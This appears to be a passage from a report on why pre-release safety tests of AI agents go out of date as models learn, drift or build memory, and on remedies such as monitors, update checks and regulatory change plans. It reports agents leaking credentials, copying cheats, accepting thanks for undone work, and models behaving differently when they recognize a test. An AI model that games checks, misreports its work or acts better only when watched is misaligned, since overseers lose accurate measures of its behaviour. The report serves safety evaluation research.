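The researchers also tested coding agents that keep their memory in plain files. They added as many as 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated work and checked whether the agents exposed passwords or similar credentials. Exposure became more common in all seven combinations of model and software. For GPT-5.4, it reached 2 of 20 requests (10 percent) on one platform and 6 of 20 (30 percent) on the other. With so few requests per test, the individual figures are rough.

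An agent with an empty memory has no violations by this measure, since it has nothing to retrieve. A pre-release assessment that starts every task with an empty memory therefore tests the agent when this risk is lowest.

### How small a change a test can detect

Retesting a model later helps only if the test can distinguish a real change from chance. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University studied this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Dispositions here are a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. Kaplan asked two small open models 30 questions about whether they would take more resources or access than their task needed, and 30 about whether they would accept being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. Kaplan also gave them 35 harmful requests.

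Each model answered every question twice. The difference between an unchanged model's two sets of answers shows how much variation to expect by chance. Kaplan used this difference to calculate the smallest change that the questions would detect 80 percent of the time. The table gives typical values in percentage points.

| Model | Self-interest | Acceptance of oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
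| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning before it answers | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning switched off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

If the same limits applied to the counting agents, every test in the table would detect the 24-point rise in the agent with the weakest prior. Only the most precise test would detect the 4.4-point rise at s = 1,000, and none would detect the half-point rise at s = 10,000. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives about 330 independent answers from each version to detect the 4.4-point rise, and about 15,000 to detect the half-point rise. Answers to rewordings of one question are not independent, so a real test would need more. Kaplan found that a better judge would hardly improve precision, because most of the variation came from the models.

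A test can also miss a change because of the conditions it runs under. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared the result with a version trained only on correct advice. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's self-interest score was only 1 point worse with reasoning on, which is within the range of chance, but 30 points worse with reasoning off. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the difference. If the developer tested only with reasoning on, a customer who switches it off to save money could expose a change that the test missed.

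Kaplan produced these changes by fine-tuning, so they don't show how much models change through use. One experiment came closer to use by putting 100 harmful medical answers in the conversation, as if the model had already given them. The self-interest score moved by less than 1 point. This result may differ from Vaid's because Vaid's agents saw a working solution to the problem they were given, while Kaplan's questions had nothing to do with medicine. On 75 percent of these questions, the model also mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 11 to 15 percent in the main experiments. If it behaves better when it recognizes a test, the score may understate how much the harmful answers changed it.

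According to Kaplan, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Kaplan cites Anthropic's 2026 system card, which reports the model's pre-release tests.

### Whether a fixed model is safer

If learning makes a test go out of date, a developer could stop the model from learning after release. Behdin and colleagues, who argue that deployed systems should keep learning, respond to this objection that fixed systems also become unsafe, because the world changes around them. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a controller trained once and then frozen fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning continues to work.

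A fixed model's violation rate can rise even though the model learns nothing. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1 percent of the time in familiar situations and 20 percent of the time in unfamiliar ones. If 5 percent of the test consists of unfamiliar situations, its violation rate on the test is about 2 percent. If the world then changes until half of all situations are unfamiliar, the rate rises to 10.5 percent. That increase is larger than the one for the learner with s = 1,000 after 100 experiences.

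But the fixed model's test results remain usable when the mix of situations changes. Testers who recorded the two rates separately can recalculate the total for the new mix, and need new tests only for situations they never covered. They can't rely on that recalculation for a learner, because both of its rates may have changed too.

Behdin and colleagues also limit their argument to systems with a trustworthy reward signal, acknowledging that a failing sensor could corrupt whatever a system learns from it. The reward signal was wrong in much the same way in Kongsilp's simulated customer service, where customers often thanked the agent for work it hadn't done. The pendulum example shows that a learner can stay competent in a changing world, but it doesn't show whether the learner would keep to a rule that its rewards don't enforce.

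A model that customers think of as fixed may also change without their knowledge. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in August 2025 that degraded Claude Sonnet 4's performance, although the interface stayed the same. At one point, errors affected up to 16 percent of requests. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

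### What each remedy can show

Developers and customers can supplement a test before release in several ways.

| Remedy | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing after simulated experience | Whether particular histories make behavior worse | The effect of histories that nobody simulated |
| Testing the learning rule | How fast behavior changes, and in response to what | What the model will encounter in use |
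| Checks at each update | Whether a new version fails known tests | Changes too small for the tests, or in behavior they don't cover |
| Monitoring in use | What the model does with real users | Harm that leaves no visible trace |
| Limits on what may change | That some changes or actions can't happen, if the limits hold | Whether behavior within the limits is safe |

Simulated experience can cover only a tiny share of possible histories. If each of 20 events can go one of two ways, there are more than a million. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that shuffling the order of an agent's experiences left most of the upward trend in place, so testers may not need to cover every order. If order didn't matter at all and the 20 events were interchangeable, testers would need only 21 cases, one for each possible number of events that went the first way.

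Testing the learning rule means measuring how easily experience changes behavior. For the counting agent, testers could provide 100 experiences in which violations pay half the time and then measure the violation rate again. If it is now r, the prior strength is

s = (50 − 100r) / (r − 0.02)

A rate of 26 percent gives s = 100. A measured rate of 2.5 percent in a test of 1,000 decisions is harder to interpret, because the true rate could easily be as high as 3.5 percent. Testers could conclude only that s is probably above about 3,000. This would still distinguish the strongest learner in the example from the others, which no test given before the learners had experience could do.

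With real models, such a result may not carry over to other settings. Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 resisted copying cheats, while OpenAI's models mostly copied them. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. The two studies used different models as well as different settings, so we can't tell which explains the reversal.

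Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write down what their application requires, test each type of risk separately, and block any model update that fails a requirement. A company might require 95 percent of database code to pass its tests and allow no security violations. The risks are scored separately because a combined score can hide a decline in one area behind an improvement in another. In a small trial with 25 prompts and several Claude models, authentication and database code stayed fairly stable from model to model, while structured data output often broke.

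A requirement of zero violations is less strict than it sounds. A model that commits no violations in 125 independent security tests could still have a true violation rate as high as 2.4 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

A series of such checks can also miss small changes that add up. Suppose the counting agent, with s = 1,000, updates after every ten experiences. Each update raises its violation rate by less than half a point. A check that compares each version with the previous one and detects only changes of 3 points or more would pass all ten updates, although the rate rises by 4.4 points in total. Comparing each version with the original release would reveal the change at about the seventh update. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes such gradual drift, in which no single step looks abnormal. It cites simulations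 where behavior diverged substantially after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as a rough order of magnitude.

Monitoring shows what a model does with its actual memory and users. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes how to test whether a memory is causing bad behavior by rerunning the agent from the same point with that memory neutralized and comparing what it does. This is a small controlled experiment on a working agent, but every comparison requires extra runs.

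Other monitors try to act before the harm occurs. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models a task as a series of states and estimates the chance that an agent will reach a violation in the next few steps. In its experiments, every agent eventually reached one if nobody intervened, and some kinds of task had a clear point of no return. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor examines what an agent has retrieved before the agent replies. It caught at least 97 percent of violations in the two simulated offices, but judging by its scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. People may start to ignore the alarms, unless they trigger something harmless, such as having the agent answer without the retrieved memory.

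The strictest limit is a prohibition enforced outside the model, where learning can't change it. Developers can also limit how an agent's memory may change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) measures drift as the distance between an agent's current memory and a trusted reference record, after converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A large distance could trigger a review, but it doesn't indicate whether a change is harmful. Updating a customer's address increases the distance, while deleting the word "not" from an instruction may hardly change it.

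### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices have dealt with this problem for longer than most AI developers. A device that reads X-rays traditionally uses a locked model, which always gives the same result for the same input. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), points out that a locked model can still become less accurate as patients and equipment change. It describes adaptive models, which change only in separate, numbered updates, as a potential middle ground between locked models and models that learn continuously.

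When both the model and the test data change, a score alone can mislead. Burgon and colleagues separate the effects with three measures:

- **Learning** is the new model's score on the new data minus the old model's score on the same data.
- **Potential** is the old model's score on the old data minus its score on the new data. It shows how much harder the new data are.
- **Retention** is the new model's average score on earlier data, with more weight on recent data.

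Suppose the old model scored 0.80 on last year's patients but only 0.70 on this year's, and the new model scores 0.78 on this year's. The update raised the score on this year's patients by 0.08 (learning), which made up for most of the 0.10 drop caused by the added difficulty (potential). The update could still look bad, because the reported score fell from 0.80 to 0.78. The change in the reported score always equals learning minus potential.

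The researchers tested the measures on chest X-rays while gradually replacing one patient population with another. When they froze all but the last layer of the network, retention stayed fairly stable but performance declined, because learning stayed below potential. The same measures could track an AI agent's behavior if the score were the share of decisions that followed a rule. Low retention would then show that an update had weakened an earlier safeguard.

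The FDA also lets manufacturers get approval for future changes. In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each. The law firm Ballard Spahr explains in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that this exemption applies only to changes the plan covers.

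The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes specified in advance, but only if the provider's technical documentation includes them. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

Under both sets of rules, approval covers a range of future behavior as well as the behavior tested. This suits a device with one task and an agreed measure of accuracy, because the manufacturer can say what will change and how it will check the result. The developer of a general AI agent can't list everything the agent might write in its notes, but could still specify which parts of the agent may change. The developer could also commit to withdrawing any version whose violation rate exceeds a stated limit when measured with the memory it has built up in use.
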